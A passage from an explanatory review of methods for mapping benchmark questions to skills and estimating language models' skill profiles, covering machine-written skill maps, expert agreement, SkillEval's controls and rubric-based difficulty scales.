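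Shared base models affect how much confidence these forecasts deserve. Four thousand modified copies of fifty base models are good evidence about the next modified copy, but for forecasting a model trained from scratch, they are closer to fifty cases than to four thousand. An analyst can estimate the error more realistically by leaving out all the models derived from one base model at a time, fitting the factors to the rest, and measuring the forecast error on the models left out.

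## Skill maps written by language models, checked against experts

Building a skill map means reading each question and deciding what it requires, whereas factor analysis starts from scores and leaves the analyst to name the factors it finds. *Text-Based Approaches to Item Alignment to Content Standards* (Fu, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that testing organisations usually have a panel of six to eight experts meet for two or three days to review a single version of a test. Even at 100 items per meeting, a panel would need more than 120 meetings to cover the 12,257-item benchmark mentioned earlier. Researchers have therefore begun to give the job to language models.

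### From questions to a list of skills

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. A language model reads each item and writes a short description of the skill it needs.
2. An embedding model turns each description into a vector (a list of numbers), so that descriptions with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.
3. A clustering algorithm groups nearby vectors, and a language model writes one name for each group.
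4. Each item receives the skill of its group, or a language model rereads the item and picks from the merged list.

Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose "calculate the net change in cash" gets the vector (0.9, 0.1), "subtract last year's cash from this year's" gets (0.8, 0.2), and "identify total equity" gets (0.1, 0.9). The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 0.99 for the two cash descriptions and 0.22 for the first and third descriptions. A clustering algorithm would merge the cash descriptions into one skill and keep the equity description separate.

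These steps don't use the response matrix. The map is a hypothesis about which skills the items require, and it would be the same whichever AI models had taken the test.

The approach goes back to Didolkar, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Metacognitive Capabilities of LLMs*. They asked GPT-4 to name a single skill for each of 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, and it produced about 5,000 different names. One problem asks for the radius of the circle inside a triangle whose area equals its perimeter. GPT-4 labelled it "understanding of triangle properties and circle radius calculation", a skill that hardly any other problem would need. Didolkar and colleagues then had GPT-4 merge the names into 117 skills, without using embeddings, and the triangle problem ended up under "understanding of triangles".

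The skill labels were meant to help models solve problems. GPT-4 chose a skill for each new problem and received worked examples of that skill before answering. It solved 53.9% of the test problems, compared with 42.2% when it was given a standard fixed set of examples. But examples from the same broad topic, such as geometry, already raised the figure to 50.3%, so the finer skills added only 3.6 of the 11.7 points. A label can also help retrieve similar problems without naming a skill needed to solve them.

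*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) arranges skills in a tree to find a model's weaknesses. The method clusters the embedded descriptions, then divides each cluster further until every leaf is a single item. A language model names the branches from the bottom up. On MATH, GPT-4o mini got 75.1% on the branch for counting combinations and arrangements, but 49.1% on the one for analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry.

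A branch counts as a weakness if the model's accuracy is significantly below a chosen threshold both in the branch as a whole and in every sufficiently large sub-branch. With a threshold of 50%, 40 right answers out of 100 would be low enough, since a model with a true success rate of 50% would get 40 or fewer right only about 3% of the time. If the failures all came from one sub-branch, that sub-branch would count as the weakness instead.

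Zeng and colleagues found that models did worse on held-out items in the weak areas their method identified than in those identified by two older methods. Their method was also better at recovering ten weaknesses they had planted in artificial results. Llama 3.1 8B improved 2.5 times as much on MATH when trained on practice problems aimed at its weak branches as when trained on general mathematics problems. However, a language model decided which held-out items tested which weakness, so the checks on held-out items and planted weaknesses rely on the same kind of judgement as the tree.

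A long professional task usually needs more than one skill, so Gupta, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, started from grading rubrics, which list the separate requirements a good answer must meet. They had a language model describe the skill behind each of 20,443 requirements from 1,161 finance and legal questions, then built a tree from the descriptions. With a suitable rubric, the lease review could have separate entries for finding the right clause and getting the arithmetic right.

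CRAFT is a method for choosing training data. Gupta and colleagues used it to train four small models on about 1,000 examples aimed at their weak skills, and compared the results with training on EvalTree's choices and on randomly chosen topics. Across 13 other benchmarks, CRAFT had the best average in seven of the eight combinations of model and field, beating the better alternative by 0.3 to 5.9 points. The error bars cover only variation between repeated answers from the same trained models, not variation from generating new data and training again, so the smallest differences mean little.

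### How closely the maps match expert ones

High agreement is easy to achieve when most entries in a map are zeros. *A Framework for Human-AI Q-Matrix Refinement* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used a thermodynamics test with 26 questions, which its developers had linked to common misconceptions, such as the belief that heat is a substance. Their map has columns for misconceptions instead of skills, and 76 of its 884 entries are links. GPT-5's map, limited to the links it was most confident about, included 41 of those 76 and 52 that the experts' map didn't have. The two maps agree on 90% of their entries, but a map with no links would agree with the experts' map on 91%.

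Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the links in both maps were placed at random. For GPT-5's map, $p_o$ is 0.902 and $p_e$ is 0.827, so kappa is 0.43. The empty map has a kappa of 0.

GPT-5's map nevertheless fitted the answers of about 614 students better than the expert map did, with an AUC of 0.780 against 0.717. This is weak evidence that GPT-5's map was more accurate, because 0.780 was the highest score among dozens of candidate maps. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, found only 24 of the 76 links in the expert map, yet its map still reached 0.752. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues warn that a better fit doesn't establish that a map describes how students think.

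Agreement also varies widely between models. Fan, Bialo and Li (2026), in *The Use of AI Tools to Develop and Validate Q-Matrices*, used a reading test with 20 questions and five skills: vocabulary, syntax, extracting explicit information, connecting ideas and making inferences. The reference was a 2013 map by Li and Suen, who had drawn on expert judgement and on students thinking aloud, then checked the map against test answers. Four doctoral students with experience of teaching English had also mapped the test, and the language models got the same training materials as they did. These are the kappas with the reference map:

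| Model family | May 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini (2.5 Pro, then 3 Pro) | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet (4, then 4.5) | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek (V3, then V3.2) | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| ChatGPT (4.5, then 5.2) | 0.24 | 0.16 |

In May 2025, Gemini did better than all four human raters, but by January 2026 every newer model did worse than all of them. The map has only 100 entries, so each kappa could easily be off by nearly 0.2, and no single drop is conclusive. Still, the results show no sign that better general reasoning leads to better skill maps.

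Language models have particular trouble telling closely related skills apart. *Scaling Item-to-Standard Alignment with Large Language Models* (Karimi-Malekabadi, Razavi and Powers, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini on 3,011 mathematics and reading questions for children from kindergarten to fifth grade, each matched to one skill by subject experts. Each question was paired with its correct skill and with three wrong ones, ranging from a skill in the other subject to a close neighbour of the correct one, and the model had to accept or reject each pair. For close neighbours, its accuracy fell as low as 45% in mathematics and 49% in reading, depending on the grade. A stricter prompt raised these figures to 54% and 71%, but the model then rejected more of the correct pairs.

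GPT-4o-mini also chose a skill for each question from the full list of 12 to 36 skills for the grade and subject. Its choice matched the experts' for 69% of the mathematics questions and 56% of the reading questions. When an embedding model first cut the list to the 15 most similar skills, agreement rose to 77% and 61%. The embedding model's first choice was right between 9% and 55% of the time, which is a reason not to rely on embeddings alone for merging skills. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and current models may do considerably better.

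A model can also match the experts by using superficial clues. Fu and colleagues trained small language models to sort reading and writing questions into ten skills. In one comparison, adding the wording of the question to the passage and any table or figure raised the models' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.75 to 0.95. But questions on the same skill often used identical wording, so a model could recognise the template without working out what the question required. Fu and colleagues therefore left the question wording out of their main experiments.

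### The same model, a different map

Comparing a single machine-written map with an expert map doesn't show how much the machine's map would change if the model wrote it again. In *Reasoning-Trace Analysis Using Large Language Models for Interpretable Q-Matrix Construction*, Zhang, Jin and Xue (2026) generated 2,000 maps for 11 fraction-subtraction questions. The published expert map has four skills: basic subtraction, simplifying, separating whole numbers from fractions, and borrowing. Four language models either wrote the whole map directly or solved each question and labelled every step with a skill.

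The researchers ran each setting 100 times and combined the runs by majority vote. On average, the combined maps matched 88% of the expert entries with the direct method and 81% with labelled steps. A map that linked every skill to every question would match 73%, because most of the expert entries are links.

Individual runs varied much more. With labelled steps, an average of 41% of entries changed at least once in 100 runs, compared with 25% for direct maps. Zhang, Jin and Xue also cite an earlier study in which regenerating a map changed the diagnosis of many students, and taking a majority vote didn't solve the problem. In two of the direct settings, Claude Haiku 4.5 produced the same map 100 times, but that map still differed from the expert one in four of 44 entries.

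Differences between maps can matter even when both fit well. Under DINA, a map built from DeepSeek's labelled steps fitted the answers of 536 test-takers as well as the expert map did. But the two maps gave 36% of the test-takers different skill profiles under G-DINA.

All 2,000 maps failed the completeness condition, which requires each skill to have a question that needs only that skill. The expert map failed it too, because every question that needs simplifying, separating or borrowing also needs basic subtraction. Li and Suen's reading map has the same problem, since none of its questions needs only syntax or only inference. More careful labelling can't fix this, so DINA would need different questions or a different set of skills.

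### Four kinds of mistake

A machine-written map can list an irrelevant skill, miss a necessary one, use the wrong level of detail, or name an item's topic instead of what makes it hard.

Irrelevant skills often come from matching keywords. In an early version of the thermodynamics experiment, models linked questions to misconceptions about heat whenever the word "temperature" appeared. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues then told the models to check that the question tested the concept, that the misconception could plausibly lead to a wrong answer, and that one of the answer options reflected it. They later added worked examples from five physics education researchers. With both changes, the AUC of GPT-5's map rose from 0.715 to 0.780.

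In the fraction study, Zhang, Jin and Xue examined 32 disagreements between machine and expert maps, and 29 were skills the machine had left out. Some of these were only labelling problems, for example when a model borrowed correctly within a step it had labelled as simplifying. A model can also omit a skill from every item. ChatGPT 5.2 listed neither vocabulary nor syntax for any question on the reading test, which removed 16 of the reference map's 34 links. A method that allows only one skill per item, such as that of Didolkar and colleagues, must omit a skill whenever an item needs two.

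The level of detail affects whether an analyst can estimate the skills. With 5,000 names for 7,500 problems, most skills would have only one or two items, while DINA needs at least three. If the names are merged too far, a broad skill such as "algebra" could hide the fact that a model handles simple equations but fails at abstract algebra. Merging can also leave duplicates. GPT-4's merged list for a set of primary-school problems still contained both "percentage_calculation" and "percentage_calculations", so an analyst could conclude that a model had mastered one and lacked the other.

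In all four of their comparisons, Gupta and colleagues got the best training results by choosing weak skills from a mix of levels in their tree. When they used one fixed level, the finest worked better in two comparisons and the next level up worked better in the other two, so no single level suited every model.

A topic label can be accurate and still be useless for prediction. The triangle problem takes one line to solve if you know that a triangle's area is half its perimeter times the radius of its inscribed circle. When the area equals the perimeter, the radius must be 2. The label "understanding of triangles" fits this problem, but it fits a question about a triangle's angles equally well, and the formula doesn't help with that question.

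Zeng and colleagues found a more serious example when they built a tree from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. On a branch about inclusive and ethical communication, weak models such as Alpaca 13B ranked above GPT-4. Many requests in that branch were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over those that refused. The ranking therefore depended on willingness to comply, although the label described the subject of the conversations. Problems like these are one reason some researchers rate how demanding an item is instead of naming its topic.

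Comparing a skill map with an expert's can reveal irrelevant and missing skills, but it is a poor test of the level of detail or the choice of labels. In all four comparisons with expert maps, people supplied the list of skills or misconceptions and the models only had to assign them. The models used by Didolkar and colleagues, EvalTree and CRAFT also have to create the list, which is arguably harder. The thermodynamics study offers a little evidence for this, because its researchers first asked for misconceptions without supplying a list and judged the results practically unusable for diagnosis.

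### Skills that a machine may not need

Even a perfect map for students could be wrong for a language model, because a skill map assumes a method of solving each item. One of the fraction questions is $4\frac{4}{12}-2\frac{7}{12}$. The expert map assumes that the solver borrows from the whole number:

$$3\frac{16}{12}-2\frac{7}{12}=1\frac{9}{12}=1\frac{3}{4}$$

But a solver can also turn both numbers into improper fractions:

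$$\frac{52}{12}-\frac{31}{12}=\frac{21}{12}=1\frac{3}{4}$$

This method doesn't require borrowing. Students can use it too, but if nearly every language model used it, borrowing would be irrelevant for the whole population of test-takers.

Asking the model which skills it used doesn't reliably show which ones it applied. On ten variants of this question, GPT-4o mini labelled all four expected skills in eight cases but got only five answers right, so it could evidently name a skill without applying it successfully. The steps a model writes down also may not be what produces its answer. Zhang, Jin and Xue cite experiments from 2024 in which language models solved mathematical tasks mainly by matching them to similar cases from training instead of applying a general rule. Such a model's success could depend on how closely a question resembles its training data, which a teacher wouldn't include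 as a skill in a map.

Human judgements of difficulty also transfer poorly to language models. *How Hard is Math?* (2026) examined problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. The difficulty scores people had assigned correlated strongly with human results but aligned poorly with measures taken from language models.

The reason ChatGPT 5.2 gave for the missing columns in its reading map was that no question depended on rare words or complicated sentences. For people learning English, that contradicts a map based partly on how students worked through the questions. It may well be true for a large language model, since vocabulary rarely stops one from understanding a short passage. Fan and colleagues were right to count the omission as disagreement with a map of student skills, but the same omission could be correct in a map for AI models.

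Answers from AI models would be the natural evidence for testing these skill maps. The thermodynamics and fraction studies compared their maps with answers from people instead.

### When the experts share a mistake

Experts may know a subject too well to notice what beginners find hard. If they all overlook a skill, a model-written map that includes it will get a lower agreement score. In the fraction study, two statistical validation methods flagged the same three links in the expert map for removal. Two of those links were for simplifying, and at least 16 of the 20 majority-vote maps left out each one. Validation methods make mistakes too, so the experts may still be right, but we can't assume these disagreements are the language models' errors.

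Checking one model's skill map against another's is also unreliable, because the two maps can match closely and still differ from the experts' map. On the reading test, the maps from ChatGPT 4.5 and DeepSeek V3 had a kappa of 0.97 with each other, but only 0.24 and 0.26 with the expert map.

Language models also learn from textbooks and research papers, so a model and an expert aren't independent judges. The fraction questions and their expert map have been public for years. To test whether the models were just recalling the map, Zhang, Jin and Xue changed the numbers in the questions and asked for direct maps again. Agreement with the experts mostly persisted, so recall probably doesn't explain it in general, though it might for Claude Haiku 4.5. But the models could still have picked up the experts' assumptions about how people subtract fractions.

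If an expert and a language model both forgot that the lease review involves a very long document, their maps could agree perfectly. The omission would show up only when models with all the listed skills failed on long documents.

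## Do machine-written skill maps explain how models answer?

A skill map can agree with an expert's and still fail to explain how AI models answer, so it also needs testing against a response matrix. The largest such test is *SKILLEVAL* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026), which estimated 100 named skills for each of 3,811 language models. The estimates were very stable, but they added little to the averages that the benchmarks already provide.

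### How SkillEval builds a profile

Arda and colleagues took the models' answers from *RouterEval* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2025), a collection of more than 200 million results from over 8,500 language models. It was compiled for research on routing, which means choosing the best model for each question. Arda and colleagues used 9,523 items from five benchmarks: MATH, BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA (graduate-level science), MuSR (puzzles set in long stories) and IFEval (instructions with checkable requirements, such as a word limit). BIG-Bench Hard supplies 60% of the items.

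GPT-4o-mini listed two to four skills for each item, which produced 13,276 different descriptions. Embedding and clustering then merged them into 100 skills. The average item ended up with about 1.5 skills, and 36 of the skills had fewer than ten items.

Three annotators with engineering degrees judged 780 sampled item-skill pairs and accepted 83.6% by majority vote. This checks for irrelevant skills, but the annotators weren't asked about missing ones. They also saw revised skill names, and some of the original names were poor. For example, the "Quadratic Formula" cluster includes a question asking for the greatest value of $(a+b)/a$ when $a$ is between −6 and −2 and $b$ is between 3 and 5. Finding the answer (1/2, at $a=-6$ and $b=3$) doesn't involve the quadratic formula.

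SkillEval then fits a neural cognitive diagnosis model:

$$P(Y_{ij}=1)=\sigma\big(f(\alpha_j\,(\boldsymbol\theta_i-\mathbf d_j)\odot\mathbf q_j)\big)$$

Here $\boldsymbol\theta_i$ contains model $i$'s 100 skill levels, each between 0 and 1, and $\mathbf d_j$ contains item $j$'s difficulty on each skill. The item's discrimination is $\alpha_j$, and its row of the skill map is $\mathbf q_j$. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, $f$ is a small neural network, and $\sigma$ is the usual S-shaped curve.

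Suppose item 5 of the toy test has a difficulty of 0.5 on both its skills and a discrimination of 0.8, and model A has levels of 0.9 in calculation and 0.3 in accounting. The network receives 0.32 for calculation, −0.16 for accounting and 0 for the other 98 skills, because the map doesn't list them for this item. The network's weights can't be negative, so a higher skill level never lowers the predicted chance of success. Unlike DINA, SkillEval doesn't fix in advance whether one skill can make up for another. It also predicts difficulty and discrimination from an item's text, so it can make predictions for items that no model has answered.

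### Why the profiles are stable

Arda and colleagues trained SkillEval five times from different random starting points. For each skill, they correlated the estimates for all 3,811 models between runs, and the average correlation was 0.96. They did the same for IRTNet, a rival method with 232 to 1,024 unnamed dimensions, and the correlations were about zero.

Rotation explains part of that failure, since unnamed axes can come out differently each time. But even the best possible realignment raised IRTNet's correlations only to between 0.10 and 0.43, and some of that correlation may be due to chance. *Plausible but Not Valid* warns, about a similar procedure, that searching for the best match between two sets of factors makes even random ones look somewhat alike.

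A fixed map would make the profiles stable even if the map were wrong. In the toy matrix, suppose we shuffle the map so that "calculation" applies to items 2, 3 and 6. Model C gets two of those three right, A and B get one each, and D gets none. Every time we retrain, C will come out best at "calculation" and D worst, although item 3 needs only accounting. The label determines which answers go into the estimate, and those answers don't change between runs. A correlation of 0.96 therefore shows that we have enough answers to estimate each column of the map, but not that the items in a column share a skill.

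Even a fixed map may not be enough when there are fewer answers. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested the same kind of neural model on school pupils, using maps written by experts, in *Towards the Identifiability and Explainability for Personalized Learner Modeling*. On one mathematics exam, the model produced different profiles in more than half the comparisons between pupils with identical answers. The profiles also agreed better with the answers used for training than with held-out ones. Li and colleagues accepted pupils with as few as 15 answers, whereas SkillEval has thousands for each language model, which probably explains much of the difference in results.

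All five SkillEval runs also used the same map. When GPT-4o-mini labelled the MATH and GPQA items twice from the question alone, the two sets of labels had a word overlap of 0.73, where 1 means identical wording. When GPT-4o-mini also saw the reference solution, its labels had an overlap of 0.37 with the question-only labels. A second language model, judging blind, showed no overall preference between the two kinds of label. Nobody has measured how much the profiles would change if the map were rewritten.

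### Comparing the skills with simpler scores

Arda and colleagues compared each model's skill estimates with its accuracy on held-out items for those skills. The average correlation was 0.73. However, some skills have easier questions than others for nearly every model, so a profile that captured only those shared differences could also get a high correlation without showing how one model differs from another.

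Their stricter test takes one skill at a time and compares models. It uses a partial correlation, which measures how closely two quantities are related after removing what a third explains:

$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Suppose estimated calculation skill ($x$) correlates at 0.8 with held-out accuracy on calculation items ($y$), and overall accuracy ($z$) correlates at 0.9 with $x$ and 0.8 with $y$. The partial correlation between $x$ and $y$, controlling for $z$, is then only 0.31, because most of the original correlation came from some models being better overall.

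Arda and colleagues did this for the 41 skills with at least ten held-out items. As a control, they kept the trained profiles and shuffled the held-out items between skills 20 times. They shuffled only within each benchmark, so a skill that consisted mostly of BIG-Bench Hard puzzles still consisted mostly of puzzles from that benchmark, but randomly assigned ones.

| Accuracy removed | Real assignments | Shuffled assignments |
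|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| On each of the 5 benchmarks | 0.135 | −0.02 |
| On each of 38 subtasks | 0.021 | Not reported |

With overall accuracy removed, a model's estimate for a skill still had a correlation of 0.22 with its results on random questions from the same benchmarks. Differences between benchmarks could therefore account for nearly two thirds of the real map's correlation of 0.35. Removing benchmark accuracy reduced the correlation to about zero for the random questions and to 0.135 for the real map. The map therefore contains information about which items go together within a benchmark, but a correlation of 0.135 corresponds to less than 2% of the remaining variance.

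On this measure, the skill estimates add almost nothing to the average scores on the benchmarks' own 38 subtasks, such as the BIG-Bench Hard puzzles about who is lying. That's not surprising, because GPT-4o-mini saw the benchmark and subtask names when it wrote the skills.

Noise makes all these correlations smaller. Suppose models' true success rates on a skill have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points after we remove subtask accuracy. With ten held-out questions, chance adds noise with a standard deviation of about 16 points, so even a perfect skill estimate would correlate at only 0.30 with the observed results. The average of 0.021 across 41 skills is still far below that, although a few of the skills could work well.

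The subtasks may themselves be good skills, in which case a map that reproduces them describes the tests well. But the lease review isn't one of the 38 subtasks, so predicting a model's performance on it requires skills that cut across them. The controls provide almost no evidence that SkillEval found any such skills.

### What the skills add to predictions

A two-parameter IRT model, which gives each AI model a single ability score, predicted individual answers better than SkillEval when other models had already answered the same questions (AUC 0.862 versus 0.817). On new questions, for which ordinary IRT has no difficulty estimates, SkillEval reached 0.722 and the best version of IRTNet reached 0.754. The results don't include a one-ability model that, like SkillEval, predicts difficulty from the text.

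The number of skills made almost no difference to predictive accuracy. Arda and colleagues tried seven settings between 50 and 500, and the AUC on new questions stayed between 0.716 and 0.721. They take this as a sign that the method is robust. It also means that we can't use predictive accuracy to decide whether 50 broad skills or 500 narrow ones give the better description.

In a further experiment, SkillEval estimated profiles for 200 language models not used in training. When it had no answers from a new model, it used the average profile and achieved an AUC of 0.68. Using all 7,618 available answers raised the AUC only to 0.69. The average profile therefore predicted which questions a model would get right almost as well as a profile estimated from the model's own answers.

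The answers were more useful for predicting scores on whole benchmarks, where the average error fell from 9.5 percentage points to 4.2. Learning that a model is good at everything improves a benchmark prediction but not the AUC for that model, which depends only on how the predictions rank the questions. SkillEval was efficient here too, with 20 adaptively chosen questions giving the same error as 100 random ones, 6.1 points. Simply counting right answers on 100 random questions gave an error of 10.7 points.

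SkillEval also predicted benchmark scores better than IRTNet did for the models it was trained on. On held-out MATH items, for example, its predicted scores correlated at 0.977 with the real ones, compared with 0.852 for IRTNet. This fits the earlier controls, in which the estimates mostly reflected how good a model was at each benchmark.

Skill profiles had some success at routing as well. SkillEval chose a model that answered correctly on 65.7% of 1,905 held-out questions, compared with 61.6% for always using the strongest single model. More than half of the gain came from MATH, where a router using one ability per model did almost as well as SkillEval (53.0% against 54.2%). The comparison doesn't include a router that picks the model that did best on the training questions for each benchmark or subtask, which would be the natural test of whether the named skills help.

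Arda and colleagues also point out that on 723 of the questions, at least one model with at most 13 billion parameters succeeded where the strongest model failed. The strongest model failed on only about 732 questions, so a small model succeeded on nearly all of them. But if just 20 models guess independently on a four-option question, the chance that at least one is right is 99.7%. The 723 successes are therefore weak evidence that small models have special skills.

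### Two withheld benchmarks

So far, every new question came from a benchmark that SkillEval had trained on. In a harder test, Arda and colleagues withheld all answers to MuSR and IFEval and trained on the other three benchmarks. On the 1,292 withheld items together, the AUC was 0.469, slightly worse than chance. They give separate results for the two benchmarks only for routing:

| Share of questions answered correctly | MuSR | IFEval |
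|---|---|---|
| Random model for each question | 41.5% | 43.7% |
| Strongest single model | 46.7% | 73.1% |
| SkillEval | 47.0% | 41.0% |

On MuSR, SkillEval beat the strongest single model by only about two questions out of 756. A router that ignored the questions entirely could have done as well, so the result doesn't show that the named skills carried over, although the SkillEval paper describes the transfer as intact. On IFEval, SkillEval did worse than choosing at random.

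Missing skills are an obvious possible cause. With IFEval and MuSR withheld, 15 of the 100 skills had no training items, so SkillEval had no answers from which to estimate them. About 23% of IFEval items need at least one of these skills, compared with under 1% of MuSR items.

Missing coverage can't explain the whole failure, as Arda and colleagues also say. Even if SkillEval got all of those IFEval items wrong, it would have answered only about 53% of the others correctly, whereas the strongest model scored 73% on the full benchmark.

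Another of their analyses offers a likely reason. They compared 81 base models with versions tuned to follow instructions. After tuning, estimated skill on IFEval was 0.126 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, but estimated skill on MATH and GPQA barely changed or fell slightly for most model families. Results in mathematics and science are therefore a weak predictor of which models will follow instructions well. If an IFEval item and a MATH item share a skill label, SkillEval can easily choose a model that is good at mathematics but ignores the IFEval item's word limit.

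The text-based difficulty estimates may also have failed, because SkillEval had no data on how models respond to questions like those in IFEval. The published results don't distinguish between these explanations.

### Letting the answers revise the skills

SkillEval keeps its map fixed, so answers can't correct a wrong entry. The text-embedding method that Liu and colleagues published in March 2026 estimates the map and the skill profiles together, using DINA:

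1. The draft map gives each problem the skill of its text cluster. The clustering uses solutions as well as problems and penalises merging across MATH's seven official topics, so all 28 clusters stay within them.
2. Each entry in the draft, whether 1 or 0, starts with a 90% probability of being right.
3. Given the current map, the algorithm draws a plausible set of skills for each language model.
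4. Given those skills, it draws a new value for each entry in the map.
5. It updates the slip and guess rates and returns to step 3, averaging over rounds so that the estimates settle down.

In step 4, the odds of an entry being 1 depend on the draft and on how much setting the entry to 1 improves the fit to the answers. If the draft has a 0, the prior log-odds are $\ln(0.1/0.9)=-2.2$, so a 1 becomes more likely than a 0 only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 2.2. Across 2,765 language models, that averages less than 0.001 per model, so the answers can easily outweigh the draft. DINA also treats closely related models as independent evidence, so the algorithm may add skills too readily.

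Liu and colleagues tested the algorithm on artificial data with 15 or 30 skills and up to 3,000 test-takers. It recovered at least 95% of the map's entries in every setting. But with 30 skills, 1,000 items and slip and guess rates of 0.3, it got every skill right for only 51% to 61% of test-takers. The draft maps in these simulations were also unusually good, already containing about 95% of the true requirements. The real draft lists one skill per problem, so it would miss half the requirements if the average problem needed two.

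The real data come from the hardest level of MATH. Liu and colleagues started with 4,491 models and 1,324 problems, then removed any with less than 5% correct answers. In the fitted results, models with all the listed skills still got a typical problem wrong about half the time. They attribute this to the difficulty of the problems, but a skill missing from the list would also raise this error rate.

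Liu and colleagues' evidence that the skills are meaningful comes mainly from reading 45 selected problems. Some of the algorithm's revisions make sense. For a problem asking for the shortest distance from the origin to a curve, it added "solve equations" to "range of functions", which fits the solution. But it also added "game theory with integers" to a simple sum of odd numbers, and a question about a matrix determinant ended up with seven skills, including "word problem with percentage". They call several such additions noise.

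When there are 28 possible skills, a reader can often find a reason for an odd label. The algorithm added the label "circles and angles" to a problem about applying a function 2,005 times, and Liu and colleagues defend this by citing a deep mathematical link between that function and rotation. The link exists, but the solution doesn't use it. A fairer test would mix real and shuffled labels and ask mathematicians to judge them without knowing which were real.

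Average estimated skill also had a rank correlation of 0.96 with overall accuracy. This is poor evidence for the map, since a shuffled map would probably give a similar figure. Models that answer more questions correctly will tend to get credit for more skills, whatever the skills are called. Liu and colleagues don't report results for a shuffled map or predictions for held-out answers, so we can't yet tell whether revising the map makes it more useful than SkillEval's fixed one.

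### Checks a skill map should pass

The most direct check is to shuffle the whole map, retrain on it and compare predictions. The shuffled map should keep the same number of items per skill and skills per item. Hardy and colleagues also refitted their models after reassigning items to benchmarks, but Arda and colleagues shuffled only the held-out items and didn't retrain. One SkillEval run takes about three hours on a single graphics card, so training on 20 shuffled maps would take about two and a half days. If the real map doesn't give clearly better predictions than the shuffled ones, its labels aren't helping with prediction. Shuffling only within subtasks would be stricter, because the real map could then give better predictions only if it added information beyond the subtask labels.

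Skill maps should be compared with simpler baselines that have the same information about the questions. *Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) predicted the answers of 41 language models using 35 mathematical skills, which a language model had assigned to the questions under expert supervision. Its AUC was at least 0.77 across benchmarks, compared with 0.50 for overall accuracy and for one-ability IRT. But those baselines gave every question the same predicted chance of success, so their AUC had to be 0.50. SkillEval reached 0.68 on its own test by giving every new model the same profile, which suggests that a baseline can do much better if it can tell easy questions from hard ones. Other useful baselines are a model's accuracy on each subtask and a single ability combined with difficulty estimated from the question's text.

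Retraining should include writing the skill map again, preferably with a different language model. Otherwise, it tests only whether the same columns give the same estimates.

Finally, the analyst should withhold an entire domain before creating the skills. Arda and colleagues withheld the answers to MuSR and IFEval, but they had already used the text of those questions to build the map, which made their test easier than one on a new domain. For the lease review, an analyst could set aside every long-document question, build the map from the rest, and check whether the skills predict which models succeed on long documents.

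## Predicting new questions, new benchmarks and later models

Withholding the long-document questions would test one kind of prediction, but other kinds are much easier. Forecasting how next year's model will do on the lease review requires far more assumptions than filling a gap in the response matrix.

| What is new | Example | What the analyst also has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | Model C's result on item 6, when C has answered other items and other models have answered item 6 | The skills behind C's other answers matter here in the usual way |
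| The item | A seventh finance question that no model has tried | Its text or skill labels show how hard it is |
| The benchmark | The lease review | The labels mean the same in the new setting, and the old tests measured every skill it needs |
| The model | A newly released model that has answered a few old items | It finds the same items hard as earlier models did |
| The generation | A model much stronger than any in the data | The fitted curves continue beyond the data, and no new skill matters |

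The order is only rough, because a new model's score on old questions can be easier to predict than a familiar model's score on a new benchmark. Other models' answers have already shown how hard the old questions are. Predictions also rest on more assumptions when several things are new at once. SkillEval's AUC was 0.722 on new items from familiar benchmarks and 0.469 on the two withheld benchmarks, which gives an idea of how much worse prediction can get with a single step.

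### Rating what a question demands

When nobody has answered a question, its difficulty has to be estimated from its text. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate the text of each question on 18 scales. With this approach, researchers define the capabilities in advance instead of deriving them through factor analysis, as described earlier.

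Eleven of the scales cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding what other people believe, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual a task is and how long a competent person would need for it. Each scale has a rubric that describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5+ and gives three example questions per level. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a guess fails, so a question with four options gets 75%.

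GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Five people rated a sample of these items and then settled on consensus ratings. GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 is usually considered good.

A skill map would give item 5 of the toy test a 1 for calculation and a 1 for accounting. The rubrics might give it level 1 for quantitative reasoning and level 3 for knowledge of applied sciences, which include business. To turn such ratings into an ability profile, Zhou and colleagues do the following for each language model:

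1. Choose a scale, such as knowledge of natural sciences, and a level, such as 3.
2. Keep the items with a rating of 3 on that scale and no more than 3 on any other.
3. Calculate the share of those items that the model got right.
4. Repeat for the other levels and fit an S-shaped curve, which falls as the demand rises.
5. Take the level at which the curve crosses 50% as the model's ability on that scale.

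Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences, based on 3,785 items, and got 62% of them right. If a benchmark's designer copied the 699 hardest items 500 times, the model's accuracy would drop below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its share of right answers at each difficulty level wouldn't change. Adding or removing other language models wouldn't change its ability either, though doing so could change the factors in a factor analysis.

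This stability is limited because a rating describes a question only as well as the rubric does, so different level-5 questions could be harder for Llama than the old ones. The second step also lets other demands affect the result. If most of the level-4 science questions also need level-4 reasoning, a model that reasons badly will seem to know little science. Gu and Xu's conditions for skill maps guard against a similar problem. Here, two of the correlations between scales are above 0.8.

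### Do the 18 scales help with prediction?

For their main predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, for each of 15 language models. It predicted whether the model would answer an item correctly from the item's 19 numbers, without using the model's ability profile. They compared it with a random forest that used an average of the question's word vectors, and with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that they had fine-tuned on the question text.

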